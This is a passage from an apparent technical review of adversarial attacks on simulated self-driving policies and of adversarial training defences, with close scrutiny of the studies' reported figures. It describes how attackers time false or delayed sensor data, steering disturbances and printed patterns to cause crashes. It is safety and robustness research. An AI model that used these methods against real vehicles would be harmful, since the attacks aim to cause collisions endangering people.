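R* is the best possible reward per episode, R̄ is the adversary's recent average, η sets the overall strength, and k (unrelated to the k in the efficiency score) controls how quickly the guidance fades. If a successful attack earns a reward of 1, R* is 1 and R̄ is roughly the collision rate. With k = 2, the guidance falls to a quarter of its full strength at a collision rate of 50% and to a hundredth at 90%.

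This formula measures how far the adversary is from a perfect attack, not from the expert's performance. If no attack could make the victim crash in more than 64% of episodes, the guidance would settle at 13% of full strength and never disappear, even if the adversary had long surpassed the expert.

### Results in the left turn and on the ramp

The expert's quality varied greatly. Against a PPO victim in the left-turn scenario, it caused collisions in 51% of episodes with ε = 0.05 and a budget of four, and in 83% with ε = 0.1 and a budget of seven. In the ramp-merging scenario, the rates for the same settings were 16% and 46%.

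Fan and colleagues chose the smaller ε and budget for their main test to find out whether a mediocre expert could still help. They compared fading guidance with no guidance and with two other ways of using the same expert. One subtracts a fixed multiple of the divergence from the adversary's reward, and the other sets a fixed limit on it. The table gives average collision rates in per cent over five training runs, with the variation between runs.

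| Scenario and victim | No guidance | Penalty in the reward | Fixed limit | Fading guidance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Left turn, PPO | 54.7 ± 9.7 | 53.5 ± 7.0 | 61.5 ± 11.5 | 63.7 ± 10.3 |
| Left turn, SAC | 72.3 ± 12.9 | 78.5 ± 1.0 | 76.8 ± 3.9 | 81.2 ± 3.9 |
| Left turn, TD3 | 39.2 ± 22.9 | 79.8 ± 0.5 | 78.2 ± 2.9 | 80.5 ± 0.6 |
| Merging, PPO | 82.5 ± 0.6 | 76.2 ± 5.2 | 70.3 ± 2.2 | 82.5 ± 3.1 |
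| Merging, SAC | 69.8 ± 4.0 | 68.2 ± 2.9 | 69.8 ± 1.9 | 70.3 ± 2.5 |
| Merging, TD3 | 65.5 ± 3.3 | 59.7 ± 2.8 | 54.2 ± 5.3 | 56.0 ± 5.9 |

In the left turn, fading guidance raised the average collision rate across the three victims from 55% to 75%. It also made training much more consistent for SAC and TD3, but the PPO results varied as much as before. The two simpler methods of using the expert averaged 71% and 72%, so most of the benefit came from having an expert at all.

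In merging, by contrast, the average fell from 73% without guidance to 70% with fading guidance, and for TD3 it fell by almost ten points. An adversary that learned from scratch was already far better than the expert, so it had little to gain from imitation. Fading guidance lowered the average less than the penalty in the reward, which averaged 68%, or the fixed limit, which averaged 65%.

Fan and colleagues report that guidance raises the collision rate by over 10%. The average across all six cases rises from 64% to 72%, which is consistent with a relative increase of that size. However, most of the increase comes from the TD3 left turn, and without it the average gain is less than two percentage points. Guidance seems to help mainly where an unguided adversary often fails to learn, provided that the adversary can learn something useful from the expert.

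They also tested other values of ε and the budget, and found that fading guidance kept its advantage over a wide range of settings. They write in their conclusion that ablation studies confirm the value of both the fading and the five-model expert, but the results section contains no such studies. The comparison with the two fixed methods gives some evidence that fading helps, but none that combining five models does.

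These results leave out the work of first training the adversaries that supply the expert's examples. For a single victim policy, it may be simpler to train several unguided adversaries and keep the best. Guidance makes more sense when a tester has to attack many similar policies and can reuse the same expert.

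## Delayed sensor data, altered steering, and objects or vehicles on the road

A learned trigger can also control when other kinds of interference occur besides computed false numbers, such as out-of-date sensor data or disturbances to the steering. An attacker cannot time a printed pattern beside the road in this way and has to choose the right place for it instead.

### Out-of-date sensor data

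In the CARLA tests by Xiong and Chang, the adversary replaces one of the policy's two inputs, either the camera image or the speed and waypoint values, with the version from ten steps earlier. The policy might then combine its current speed with an image taken before the car in front braked. Both inputs are real sensor data, so the attack has no bound ε.

Driving software usually pairs messages from different sensors if their timestamps are close enough. This check does not cover the content, so old data with a recent timestamp would pass. Xiong and Chang swap the data inside the simulator and do not model how anyone would delay a real sensor. They also do not give the length of a time step. If it is 0.1 seconds, the old data is one second out of date, and a car moving at 10 m/s has travelled 10 metres in that time.

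A delay matters only if the data has changed in the meantime. Suppose that a policy's action never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Delaying sensor m then changes the action by at most

L × d(oᵐₜ₋₁₀, oᵐₜ),

where d measures the difference between the old and current data. In a queue at a red light, the two images are nearly identical and the delay does almost nothing. In dense moving traffic, a car may have appeared since the older image. The better sensor to delay depends both on how much its data has changed and on how strongly the policy responds to it. Xiong and Chang expect the numbers to be the more sensitive input, because speed bears directly on control, but they do not report which input their adversary delayed more often.

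The adversary could attack up to 30 times in an episode of at most 50 steps. The table gives collision rates, with the average number of attacks in brackets. DARRL is the robustly trained policy by He and colleagues, and the last column is for a policy built on a vision-language model (VLM), which processes images and text together.

| Attack | PPO | SAC | DARRL | VLM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 6.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2% |
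| Delay of one random input at random steps | 4.0% (29.5) | 4.0% (29.8) | 4.4% (29.8) | 0% (30.0) |
| Delay of both inputs at random steps | 12.0% (28.9) | 5.2% (29.7) | 6.8% (29.5) | 2% (29.9) |
| Gradient attack at learned steps | 16.8% (29.4) | 16.8% (29.5) | 32.2% (28.9) | 2% (30.0) |
| Delay at learned steps | 35.6% (24.2) | 18.2% (25.6) | 18.6% (26.1) | 62% (27.0) |

For the PPO policy, the learned delay caused more than twice as many collisions as the gradient attack. For SAC, the 1.4-point gap could easily be due to chance over 250 episodes. Both comparisons depend on the gradient attack's ε, which the experimental setup does not include.

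Under the gradient attack, the DARRL policy crashed almost twice as often as the PPO and SAC policies, which is odd because DARRL was trained to be robust. Xiong and Chang reimplemented the method for CARLA, so the weakness may come from their version. They conclude that a policy can resist false data and still be vulnerable to delay. The PPO and VLM results support this conclusion better than the DARRL result does, because delay was the weaker attack on DARRL.

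These attacks are far more frequent than those in SUMO. On average, the adversary acted on 24 to 27 steps per episode, about half of a full episode, while the timed attack by Fan and colleagues on the left turn acted on about three. Against PPO, the delay attack acted 17.8% less often than the gradient attack, in part because crashes end episodes early.

The results for the VLM policy are the clearest evidence that timing matters. The policy's text instruction stays the same throughout the episode, so the adversary delays only images. The learned attack caused collisions in 62% of episodes, compared with at most 2% for the random attacks. If the random attacks also delayed only images, they differ from the learned attack only in when they act.

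However, random attacks scatter the delayed steps, so the policy keeps switching between old and current images. A learned adversary can instead delay the images for one long stretch. Xiong and Chang do not test an unbroken delay starting at a random step, which would show whether the length of the stretch or its timing made the attack effective. They do cite *SlowPerception*, an attack with a preset delay schedule that caused collisions in 97% of tests.

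The VLM results also contain an error. One random attack averaged 30.00 attacks per episode with a budget of 30, so it must have used the full budget in nearly every episode, yet the printed variance is 0.31. All four variances in that column nearly match those for the PPO policy and were probably taken from those results by mistake. The collision rates are all multiples of 2%, as they would be if each came from a single set of 50 episodes. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the 62% rate is about 48% to 74%, still far above the rates for the other attacks.

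### Disturbing the steering at the right second

*Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tests attacks on the steering command instead of the observation, on a simulated motorway in CARLA. A car travelling at 16 m/s had to overtake six others moving at 6 m/s. The adversary could push the steering to either side but could not control the accelerator or brakes, so the car could still slow down to avoid a crash.

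Wu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks*, extended the experiments. In their version, the steering command u, which runs from −1 to 1, follows

uₜ = 0.1(Δₜ + δₜ) + 0.9uₜ₋₁,

where Δₜ is the driving system's own adjustment and δₜ is the disturbance, with |δₜ| ≤ ε. There is no limit on the number of attacked steps.

Each step lasts 0.1 seconds, and a disturbance of 0.5 for one step shifts the command by only 0.05. If the adversary sustains the disturbance for a second, or ten steps, the shift grows to 0.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.33, unless the driving system corrects it. Because a single step has so little effect, the adversary has to find the right one-second period to attack.

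Wu and colleagues define the critical moments by geometry. Let ê be the direction from the victim's car to the nearest other car and v̂ the direction in which that car is travelling. A moment is critical when

|ê · v̂| ≤ cos 30° ≈ 0.87,

meaning that the line between the cars is at least 30° away from the other car's direction of travel. With lanes 3.5 metres wide, an overtaking car in the next lane meets this condition from about six metres behind the other car to six metres ahead. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, it has passed through this zone in 1.2 seconds.

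The rule enters the adversary's reward instead of switching the attack on and off directly:

r̄ₜ = Cₜ + Iₜhₜ − (1 − Iₜ)|δₜ|.

Cₜ is positive for a side collision, negative for any other collision and zero otherwise. Iₜ is 1 at a critical moment and 0 at other times, and hₜ is higher the more directly the victim's car is heading for its neighbour. The adversary earns reward for turning the car towards its neighbour at critical moments and loses reward for disturbing the steering at other times. This reward gives the adversary useful feedback before its first crash, unlike the collision-only reward used for the left turn. However, researchers have to decide in advance which moments are critical, and their rule suits side collisions during overtaking but not, for example, a crossing at a junction.

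### Learned and modular drivers under attack

Wu and colleagues compared two driving systems. The end-to-end policy, trained with SAC, converts images directly into steering and acceleration. The modular system, CARLA's Autopilot, plans a path and follows it using a feedback controller that measures the car's deviation and steers it back. Without an attack, neither system crashed.

The end-to-end policy was somewhat easier to crash than the modular system. Most attacks on it succeeded once the average disturbance exceeded about 0.5, compared with about 0.6 for the modular system. Successful attacks took an average of 0.87 seconds against the end-to-end policy (0.3 at the fastest) and 1.14 seconds against the modular system (0.9 at the fastest). Wu and colleagues compare these times with 1.25 seconds, the fastest human reaction they cite for complex traffic, so a human driver would usually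 be too late to intervene.

They attribute the difference to the feedback controller, which immediately corrects any deviation from the path. The SAC policy's reward combines several aims, and the policy may give up some precision for speed. But the tests covered only one example of each design, with ten episodes at each of 13 limits on the disturbance. The gap between 0.5 and 0.6 is only one step on that scale, so it is weak evidence about the two designs in general.

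In their 2025 experiments, Wu and colleagues again found that the modular system coped well with small disturbances, but it was highly vulnerable to large ones. The end-to-end policy followed its path less precisely than the modular system under small disturbances but coped better with large ones. The researchers also tested a learned policy that receives eight numbers, including the car's speed and its deviation from the planned direction, instead of images. This policy stayed stable up to a certain size of disturbance and then deteriorated sharply. The main measure was deviation from the path, which matters less than collisions but shows differences between cars that do not crash.

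The 2025 study also includes two controls. One applies random disturbances during a randomly chosen 2.5-second period. The other applies them only at critical moments, so the attack is well timed but its direction is still random. Wu and colleagues report that the learned adversary clearly outperformed such baselines, which suggests that good timing is not enough if the disturbance is in the wrong direction.

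Good timing also depends on what the adversary can observe. One adversary received images of the surrounding traffic, while another received only measurements of the car's own motion. The second could not learn the attack from the ordinary reward, so Wu and colleagues trained it to imitate the first. It then also caused side collisions, but less reliably than the first.

### Retraining against steering attacks

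In *Effects of Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks on Autonomous Driving Agents*, Wu, Lou and colleagues (2023) tried to make the end-to-end policy more robust by training it further while the adversary attacked, with ε varying between 0 and 1. They report that this fine-tuning helped the policy stay on its path under attack but made it deviate more when there was little or no attack, because the network had lost some of its ability to drive normally. Adding more attack-free episodes to the training reduced the problem but didn't solve it.

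They then used a progressive neural network, which leaves the original network unchanged and adds a second one for driving under attack. It did better than fine-tuning during attacks, and it kept its normal driving because it could switch back to the original network. However, the switch depended on the size of ε, which the researchers knew because they had set it. A real car would first have to recognise that it was under attack.

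Retraining may also prepare a policy for only one attacker. *Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises this objection to an earlier defensive controller designed around one learned attacker. Nobody had tested that controller against attacks with a different strength, frequency or pattern.

Wu and colleagues (2025) combined the two designs. They kept the modular system's feedback controller and added a learned correction that switches on when a detector finds that the car's motion doesn't match its commands. This reduced deviation from the path by up to 78% under attack.

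### A policy that ignored false sensor readings

*Robustness of RL-Based Autonomous Driving to Adversarial Inputs* (He and Mori, 2024), a small study of a simple Q-learning driver in TORCS, attacked the car with false sensor readings and had a success rate close to zero. Fixed thresholds triggered the attack when the car was turning left while already on the left side of its lane, or turning right while on the right side. The attack then shifted the readings for the car's angle and position by 0.1 or 0.3, in the direction most likely to cause a crash.

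He and Mori attribute this mainly to the driver having only five steering settings: −0.5, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.5. A small change in the input usually doesn't change which setting the driver chooses. When they changed the action itself to a neighbouring setting, the attack succeeded in about 60% of 50 runs with one pair of thresholds and 78% with a pair that triggered more often.

Coarse steering cannot fully explain He and Mori's result, because Sun and colleagues crashed a TORCS policy that had seven steering positions. He and Mori shifted two readings by fixed amounts and did not compute the perturbations from the policy's gradients. Their result shows that a simple driver can ignore such crude errors, but not that it would withstand an optimised attack. They leave policies with continuous actions, such as those in the left-turn tests, to future work.

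### Patterns beside the road

Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, replaced the changing perturbation with a fixed one. They placed a rectangle with a computed grey pattern beside the track in CarRacing, a simple top-down driving game, aiming to bring the car to a chosen place, such as off the road on the right, within 25 steps.

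Since the pattern cannot change as the car passes, the same image has to work from every position along the way. The researchers trained a model to predict the next view of the track from the current view and action. They could then compute how a change to the pattern would affect the whole 25-step drive, and adjusted it to minimise

Σₜ ‖oₜ − o_target‖²,

the total squared difference between the predicted views and the view at the chosen destination. The attack is white-box.

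The car reached roughly the intended place in all three situations tested, though not always at the intended angle. On the straight, it ended up partly rather than completely off the road. The pattern reduced the reward collected over the 25 steps by 18% on the straight and 32% in each of the two bends. Random patterns reduced the reward by 11% in the right bend and had no effect on the straight or in the left bend. The track had no other vehicles, so the experiment did not measure collisions.

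The pattern was conspicuous, with an ε of 0.9 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which allows almost any shade of grey. With ε = 0.1, it changed the car's actions no more than a random pattern did. Moving the rectangle away from the track until it was partly out of view weakened the attack. Extending the period from 25 to 30 steps also made the attack slightly less accurate, because the car had driven past the pattern by then.

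Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a printed pattern on a small physical robot that navigated by camera and could go forward, turn left or turn right. To allow for imperfect printing and placement, the researchers optimised the pattern over random crops, rotations and changes in brightness. With the pattern directly in front of the robot, the attack succeeded in 55% of cases when they used the policy's gradients and in 50% when they could only query the policy. In other positions, the rates fell to between 29% and 48%. The attack aimed to cause a single bad decision, such as one leading to a collision, so these percentages are not collision rates.

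Newer work uses more realistic driving systems. *UniAda* (2026) computes image perturbations intended to make driving models steer right and accelerate, and tests them on 14 videos. One model's steering was wrong by 25.6° on average and by 43.4° in the worst video. These figures measure the command for each frame but not where a car would end up, because a wrong command doesn't change the rest of the video.

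*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested adversarial patches on complete driving systems from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition, while the systems were driving. Some patches made a neural network issue a wrong command to stop or steer, but in some systems a feedback controller or a rule based on GPS position overrode it. Testing an attack on the network alone can therefore overstate the danger to the whole car.

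### Changing the road surface

Pan and colleagues also changed how the simulated world behaved rather than what the policy observed. In TORCS, their adversary could alter road friction and the size of bumps by up to 10% to bring the car to a chosen bad state. A learned search brought the car only slightly closer to that state than random changes did (a distance of 22.75 compared with 25.02). In tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the learned search brought the robot almost exactly to the target state (0.0017 compared with 1.89).

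They conclude that changes to road conditions may be a more realistic threat than false observations, because the attacker does not need access to the car's software. The TORCS figures give limited support for this, since they include no distance for the unaltered road and no collision rate. A wet road can lose far more than 10% of its friction, so a policy that failed after a 10% change would be unsafe in ordinary rain even without an attacker.

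In another experiment, which concerns timing more directly, they computed a single perturbation from 12 of the first 60 frames of a TORCS drive and applied it to every later frame. Without an attack, the policy collected a reward of 571 over the first 500 frames. The reward fell to 30 when they used the 12 frames in which the policy's value estimates differed most between actions, but only to 303 when they used the 12 in which the estimates differed least. Although the attack was continuous, it was most effective when computed from the frames in which the choice of action mattered most.

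### Other vehicles trained to cause crashes

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles* (Behzadan and Munir, 2019) trained a car in TORCS to collide with another one. Its reward at each step was 200 for a collision minus the distance to the target car, so it learned to get close before it had caused any crashes. It had no separate trigger for timing the collision.

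The time the adversary took to cause a collision served as a measure of how well the target driver avoided crashes. Averaged over 100 runs, a driver trained by deep reinforcement learning lasted 51.3 seconds, and one based on model-predictive control, which plans ahead using a model of the car, lasted 22.4 seconds. The adversary also needed more training against the learned driver, about 890 episodes compared with 470.

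The learned driver did better than the modular system here, but crashed sooner in the 2023 steering tests. Responding to an approaching car and to a disturbance in one's own steering take different abilities, so the results do not conflict. Time to collision also depends on how quickly the adversary can catch its target, so a faster driver might score well without being better at avoiding crashes.

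### Concentrating safety tests on dangerous moments

Other vehicles can also test a car without behaving like attackers. Feng, Sun and colleagues wanted to estimate how often a self-driving car would crash in normal traffic (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). Because such crashes are so rare that ordinary test driving takes too long, they trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres more often, then corrected the results to account for this.

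Training is also difficult because crashes are rare. Almost every step of a motorway drive is uneventful, and the random variation from those steps obscures the few that explain a crash. Feng and colleagues gave each step a criticality score, a deliberately high estimate of the chance of a crash within a short period such as the next second. They removed the uncritical steps and joined the rest, so that credit for a crash passed directly from one critical step to the previous one.

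In one test, this removed 99.3% of the steps. PPO trained on the remaining steps learned to make the test car crash, while PPO trained on all the data made no progress. Trajectory clipping in the left-turn attack has a similar purpose, but it removes only the steps after the last attack and keeps the uneventful ones before it.

The correction uses importance sampling. Suppose human drivers make a dangerous cut-in once in 10,000 opportunities, and the simulated drivers make it once in ten. A crash that follows then counts as

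0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001

of a crash. More generally, each crash receives the weight P(x)/q(x), the probability of that sequence of manoeuvres in normal traffic divided by its probability in the test. With these weights, the expected result is the crash rate in normal traffic, provided that the model of human driving is accurate.

On a simulated two-lane motorway, the test car crashed in 0.32% of 400-metre drives among the trained vehicles, about 20,000 times its crash rate in normal simulated traffic. Feng and colleagues needed 190 million ordinary drives, or about 91,000 accelerated ones, to estimate the normal rate with the chosen precision. The accelerated drives reduced the total distance from 76 million kilometres to about 36,000, a factor of roughly 2,100.

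The accelerated test reduces the number of drives needed by a smaller factor than it increases the crash rate, because some crashes are weighted much more heavily than others. The 190 million ordinary drives would contain about 30 crashes. The accelerated test produces that many in roughly 9,300 drives, but needs about ten times that number of drives to reach the same precision. At a simulated roundabout with heavy traffic, the method was about 2,400 times faster than ordinary testing.

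Collision rates under attack cannot be corrected in a similar way, because no data show how often someone would falsify a car's observations, whereas data on human driving can show how often people cut in. A collision rate of 90% under attack applies only if the attack takes place and cannot be converted into crashes per kilometre.

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on a motorway track and an urban track. The other vehicles existed only in SUMO, which exchanged positions with the real car. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes a later test of this kind at Mcity, a test site in Michigan, with a newer version of Autoware. Over several laps, the real car had various virtual crashes, consistent with the simulations. The researchers bypassed the perception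 system and gave the software the true positions of the virtual vehicles, so the test covered only the car's decisions, as in the SUMO left turn.

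## Training driving policies to withstand timed attacks

A developer who can train an adversary to make a driving policy crash can also let the policy practise against it. This is adversarial training: the policy learns to drive while an adversary interferes, so that it finds out how to act when its data may be wrong. The two sides usually take turns:

1. Freeze the driving policy and train the adversary against it.
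2. Freeze the adversary and train the driving policy in episodes where that adversary attacks.
3. Repeat for many rounds, then keep the driving policy and discard the adversary.

In the first step, the adversary attacks a fixed driving policy, as in the attacks described so far. The second step is harder for the driving policy because it cannot tell which observations are false. Remembering earlier observations can help. When Zhang and colleagues trained simulated walking robots this way in 2021, policies with memory scored higher under the worst attack in all four tasks than policies without it. The left-turn policies react only to the current observation.

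### How the two sides can fail to improve together

Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to keep or change lanes on an empty road while an adversary disturbed its steering and acceleration by up to 20% of the maximum. They saw three kinds of failure with zero-sum rewards. Some drivers became too cautious, and some failed so often early in training that they never recovered. Others learned to handle an adversary that had settled on the largest disturbance at every step, but coped badly with other patterns.

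Two changes together solved most of this. The adversary earned a bonus for staying below the maximum disturbance, so a weak driver could practise on weak disturbances first. Each side also trained against the average of its opponent's past behaviour instead of the latest version. The resulting driver never left the road in the tests under attack. However, most of the other adversarially trained drivers were less safe and less efficient than one with ordinary training.

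Training against a weak adversary can also make a policy perform worse under a stronger attack. On Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, Zhang and colleagues tested a policy that an earlier method had trained against a simple gradient attack. It scored 291 under the strongest attack they tried, while a policy with no adversarial training scored 636.

Some recent work trains driving policies against dangerous traffic instead of false data. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), for example, the adversary makes other vehicles cut in, brake suddenly or turn left in front of the car.

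### Why continuous attacks make poor training data

If the adversary attacks at every step, the driving policy never learns from correct data. It may become cautious even on stretches where a false observation could do no harm. It may also lose some of its ability to drive normally, as Wu and colleagues found when they retrained a policy against steering attacks.

Timed attacks leave most of the training data clean, so attacked steps are scarce. With at most five attacks in a 30-step episode, they make up no more than a sixth of the stored steps. A training batch of 64 steps drawn uniformly from memory would contain at most about 11 of them on average. Wei and colleagues designed their defence to address this shortage.

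### DARRL, the earlier baseline

He, Huang and Lv (2024) introduced DARRL in *Trustworthy autonomous driving via defense-aware robust reinforcement learning against worst-case observational perturbations* and tested it on a motorway, a ramp and an intersection. Its adversary approximates the worst false observation, the one most likely to cause a safety violation such as a collision. The driving policy maximises its reward while keeping within set limits both how much the false observation changes its behaviour and the safety cost that results.

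Fan and colleagues call this adversary myopic because it optimises one step at a time, so a policy trained against it rarely encounters early attacks that set up a later crash.

### IGCARL: a collision-seeking adversary and two constraints

In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan and colleagues propose IGCARL (intelligent general-sum constrained adversarial reinforcement learning). Its adversary is trained with SAC, gets a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and chooses a target action at every step. It has no attack budget, but it can plan several steps ahead because it learns from whole episodes.

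The driving policy maximises its usual reward for speed and safety, subject to two constraints:

- **Collision risk:** E[ min(Q₁(o, a), Q₂(o, a)) ] ≤ 0.01
- **Change in action:** E[ (π(o) − π(o′))² ] ≤ 0.01

Q₁ and Q₂ are the adversary's two estimates of its future reward if the car takes action a. A high estimate means the action leaves the car exposed to a crash. The first constraint applies to the actions the policy takes on correct data and is meant to preserve safe driving when nobody attacks.

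SAC's forecasts also include its bonus for varied actions, so the limit of 0.01 does not correspond to a 1% risk of collision. With the study's settings, an adversary that chose accelerations uniformly at random would collect about 0.07 per future step from this bonus alone. The constraint also uses the lower of the two forecasts, which sensibly helps keep an adversary from overestimating its chances but can make a driver underestimate the danger.

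The second constraint limits how far false data can move the action. If actions run from −1 to 1, an average squared change of 0.01 corresponds to a typical change of 0.1, or 0.76 m/s². Individual changes can be larger. In an example from Fan and colleagues, braking at 6 m/s² instead of 5 is harmless, but switching from braking to accelerating could be fatal.

Training enforces each constraint through a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

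λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − limit)),

where C is the measured value and α a small step size. The weight grows while the policy breaks the limit and shrinks once it complies, so the developer chooses the limit and not the weight.

Fan and colleagues tested the policies under continuous attack, with 200 episodes per evaluation. The table gives collision rates in per cent. SAC-Lag is a version of SAC with a safety constraint but no adversarial training.

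| Policy | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO | 0.0 | 58.7 | 96.5 | 99.0 |
| SAC | 0.0 | 0.6 | 64.6 | 93.5 |
| SAC-Lag | 0.0 | 1.4 | 83.3 | 92.3 |
| DARRL | 1.5 | 2.5 | 42.8 | 31.8 |
| IGCARL | 0.0 | 4.0 | 25.5 | 12.8 |

The paper reports that IGCARL's success rates were 30.1% and 27.9% higher than DARRL's at the two larger values of ε. These are relative gains, equal to 17.25 percentage points (from 57.25% to 74.50%) and 19 percentage points (from 68.17% to 87.17%). The abstract's figure of "at least 27.9%" leaves out ε = 0.01, where IGCARL crashed slightly more often than DARRL, SAC and SAC-Lag.

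Oddly, IGCARL crashed half as often at ε = 0.05 as at 0.03. Every perturbation allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.05, so the best attack at 0.05 must be at least as effective against the same policy. Either Fan and colleagues trained a separate policy for each ε, or the adversary at 0.05 fell well short of the best attack, in which case 12.8% understates the danger.

### CARRL: training for sparse attacks

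CARRL (criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning), the method in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, trains against an adversary that may attack at most five times per episode. This adversary also earns a reward only for collisions, and it updates its trigger and target action separately. The driving policy learns with SAC and solves

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

subject to E[ D_KL( π(· | o) ‖ π(· | o′) ) | x = 1 ] ≤ 0.1.

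The KL divergence compares the policy's action probabilities on the true observation with those on the false one. The condition x = 1 restricts the average to attacked steps. On clean steps the two observations are identical and the divergence is zero, so including them would lower the average. If half the batch were clean, capping the overall average at 0.1 would allow an average of 0.2 on the attacked steps.

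The limit gives less protection when the policy is more random. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is d²/(2σ²), where d is the distance between their means. A limit of 0.1 therefore allows d ≈ 0.45σ. With σ = 0.2, that is a shift of about 0.09 on the action scale, or 0.7 m/s². If σ were twice as large, the mean could shift twice as far within the same limit.

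Because attacked steps are scarce, Wei and colleagues store them separately from clean steps and draw half of every training batch from each store. A batch of 64 then contains 32 attacked steps instead of about 11. If the adversary used all five attacks in every 30-step episode, training would reuse each attacked step five times as often as each clean one.

In the method as printed, the driving policy forecasts its future reward as if the next observation were correct. This may weaken the defence, because the forecast leaves out the danger of attacks at consecutive steps, which the adversary is free to make.

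### Results with at most five attacks

The next table gives Wei and colleagues' collision rates in per cent and, in the last column, average speeds without an attack.

| Policy | No attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO | 0.00 | 82.17 | 87.33 | 90.00 | 12.97 |
| SAC | 10.83 | 56.67 | 87.00 | 90.83 | 12.81 |
| TD3 | 12.67 | 57.67 | 82.50 | 89.50 | 12.76 |
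| SAC-Lag | 3.67 | 31.83 | 50.50 | 61.33 | 12.68 |
| FNI-RL | 0.00 | 56.33 | 76.67 | 87.33 | 12.62 |
| DARRL | 18.33 | 51.83 | 57.83 | 65.17 | 12.73 |
| CARRL | 0.00 | 3.67 | 4.40 | 38.67 | 10.98 |

At the two smaller values of ε, the defence prevented almost all crashes. SAC-Lag, the best of the other policies under attack, still crashed in about a third of episodes at one of these values and about half at the other.

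The paper's summary figures need care, since it writes percentage points as "%". Its abstract promises a collision rate lower "by at least 22.66%", which is the gap between CARRL and SAC-Lag at ε = 0.07 in points:

| ε | Reduction from SAC-Lag, in points | Relative reduction |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.03 | 28.16 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 46.10 | 91% |
| 0.07 | 22.66 | 37% |

The introduction reports a collision rate of 3.67% together with a reduction of 46.1%, but the rate is for ε = 0.03 and the reduction is for ε = 0.05.

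Some of the underlying figures also look doubtful. Wei and colleagues describe five training runs with 500 test episodes each, so every average should be a multiple of 0.04%. A reported average of 3.67% is impossible with that design, but would fit three runs of 200 episodes. At ε = 0.07, CARRL succeeded in 61.33% of episodes and crashed in 38.67%, while SAC-Lag succeeded in 38.67% and crashed in 61.33%. All four figures have the same spread of ±0.29, even though SAC-Lag's results varied by 5 to 10 points between runs at smaller values of ε. This could be coincidence or a copying mistake, and the abstract's main figure is based on these two rows.

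CARRL kept its advantage when Wei and colleagues changed the traffic density. In light traffic, its success rate was 26.5 to 41.5 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. In heavy traffic, its success rate was close to 100% at ε = 0.03 and still above 50% at ε = 0.07.

### The weak baseline

DARRL crashed in 18.33% of episodes with no attack, more than any other policy in the comparison. In Fan and colleagues' study of the same left turn, it crashed in only 1.5%, and the reported spread implies that four of five training runs had no crashes and the fifth had 7.5%. DARRL was designed by He and colleagues, but the Beijing Jiaotong group ran both left-turn studies, so the difference probably comes from how the group trained it each time.

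This affects the results under attack too. At ε = 0.05, DARRL crashed in 57.83% of Wei and colleagues' episodes, where the adversary could attack five times, but in only 31.83% of Fan and colleagues' episodes, where the adversary attacked at every step. An equally good policy should not crash less often when it is attacked more, so the version of DARRL that Wei and colleagues compared with CARRL was probably a poor one.

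CARRL keeps its lead even when crashes that would have happened without an attack are excluded. At ε = 0.03, the adversary caused crashes in about 41% of DARRL's otherwise safe episodes, compared with 3.67% of CARRL's. Wei and colleagues do not include IGCARL, which the same group had already developed and which would have been a better test of progress.

### The sharp loss at ε = 0.07

Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.07 increased CARRL's collision rate almost ninefold. Undefended policies show a similar jump at smaller errors, as SAC did between ε = 0.01 and 0.03 in Fan and colleagues' test. Adversarial training appears to have raised the error size at which collisions jump without preventing the jump.

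A sudden rise is plausible because a collision either happens or doesn't. Suppose a car must brake at 3 m/s² or more to stop in time, and its policy would normally brake at 5.5 m/s². If a false observation weakens the braking by 2 m/s², the car still stops in time, but if it weakens the braking by 2.8 m/s², the car crashes.

Whether the collapse shows a limit of the method depends on how Wei and colleagues trained the policy. They list all three values of ε among their settings but give only one set of results without an attack, which suggests that they tested a single policy at all three. If they trained that policy against errors of up to 0.05, it failed against errors larger than those in its training, and training at 0.07 might help. If they trained a new policy for each ε, the method itself stopped working at 0.07.

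There may also be a limit to how robust training can make a policy. If the distance input spans 200 metres, a perturbation of ε = 0.07 can shift a car's apparent position by 14 metres, and a policy that receives only the current observation cannot distinguish a safe gap from one that is 14 metres too short.

### Robustness and speed

Without an attack, CARRL averaged 10.98 m/s, 15% slower than PPO's 12.97 m/s. Wei and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade for safety. Some loss of speed is to be expected because a safe driver has to allow for error in the reported distances. If a car reported at 40 metres might really be at 30, the driver has to act as though it were at 30, and so will turn down gaps that are wide enough.

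Slower driving also makes crashes easier to avoid, however the policy handles false data. Under full braking, a car needs 11.1 metres to stop from 12.97 m/s and 7.9 metres from 10.98 m/s. The study doesn't test an ordinary PPO policy with its top speed capped at about 11 m/s, which would be a natural control. But low speed is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because under attack at ε = 0.05, SAC-Lag crashed in half its episodes while averaging 11.72 m/s, not much faster than CARRL's 10.91 m/s.

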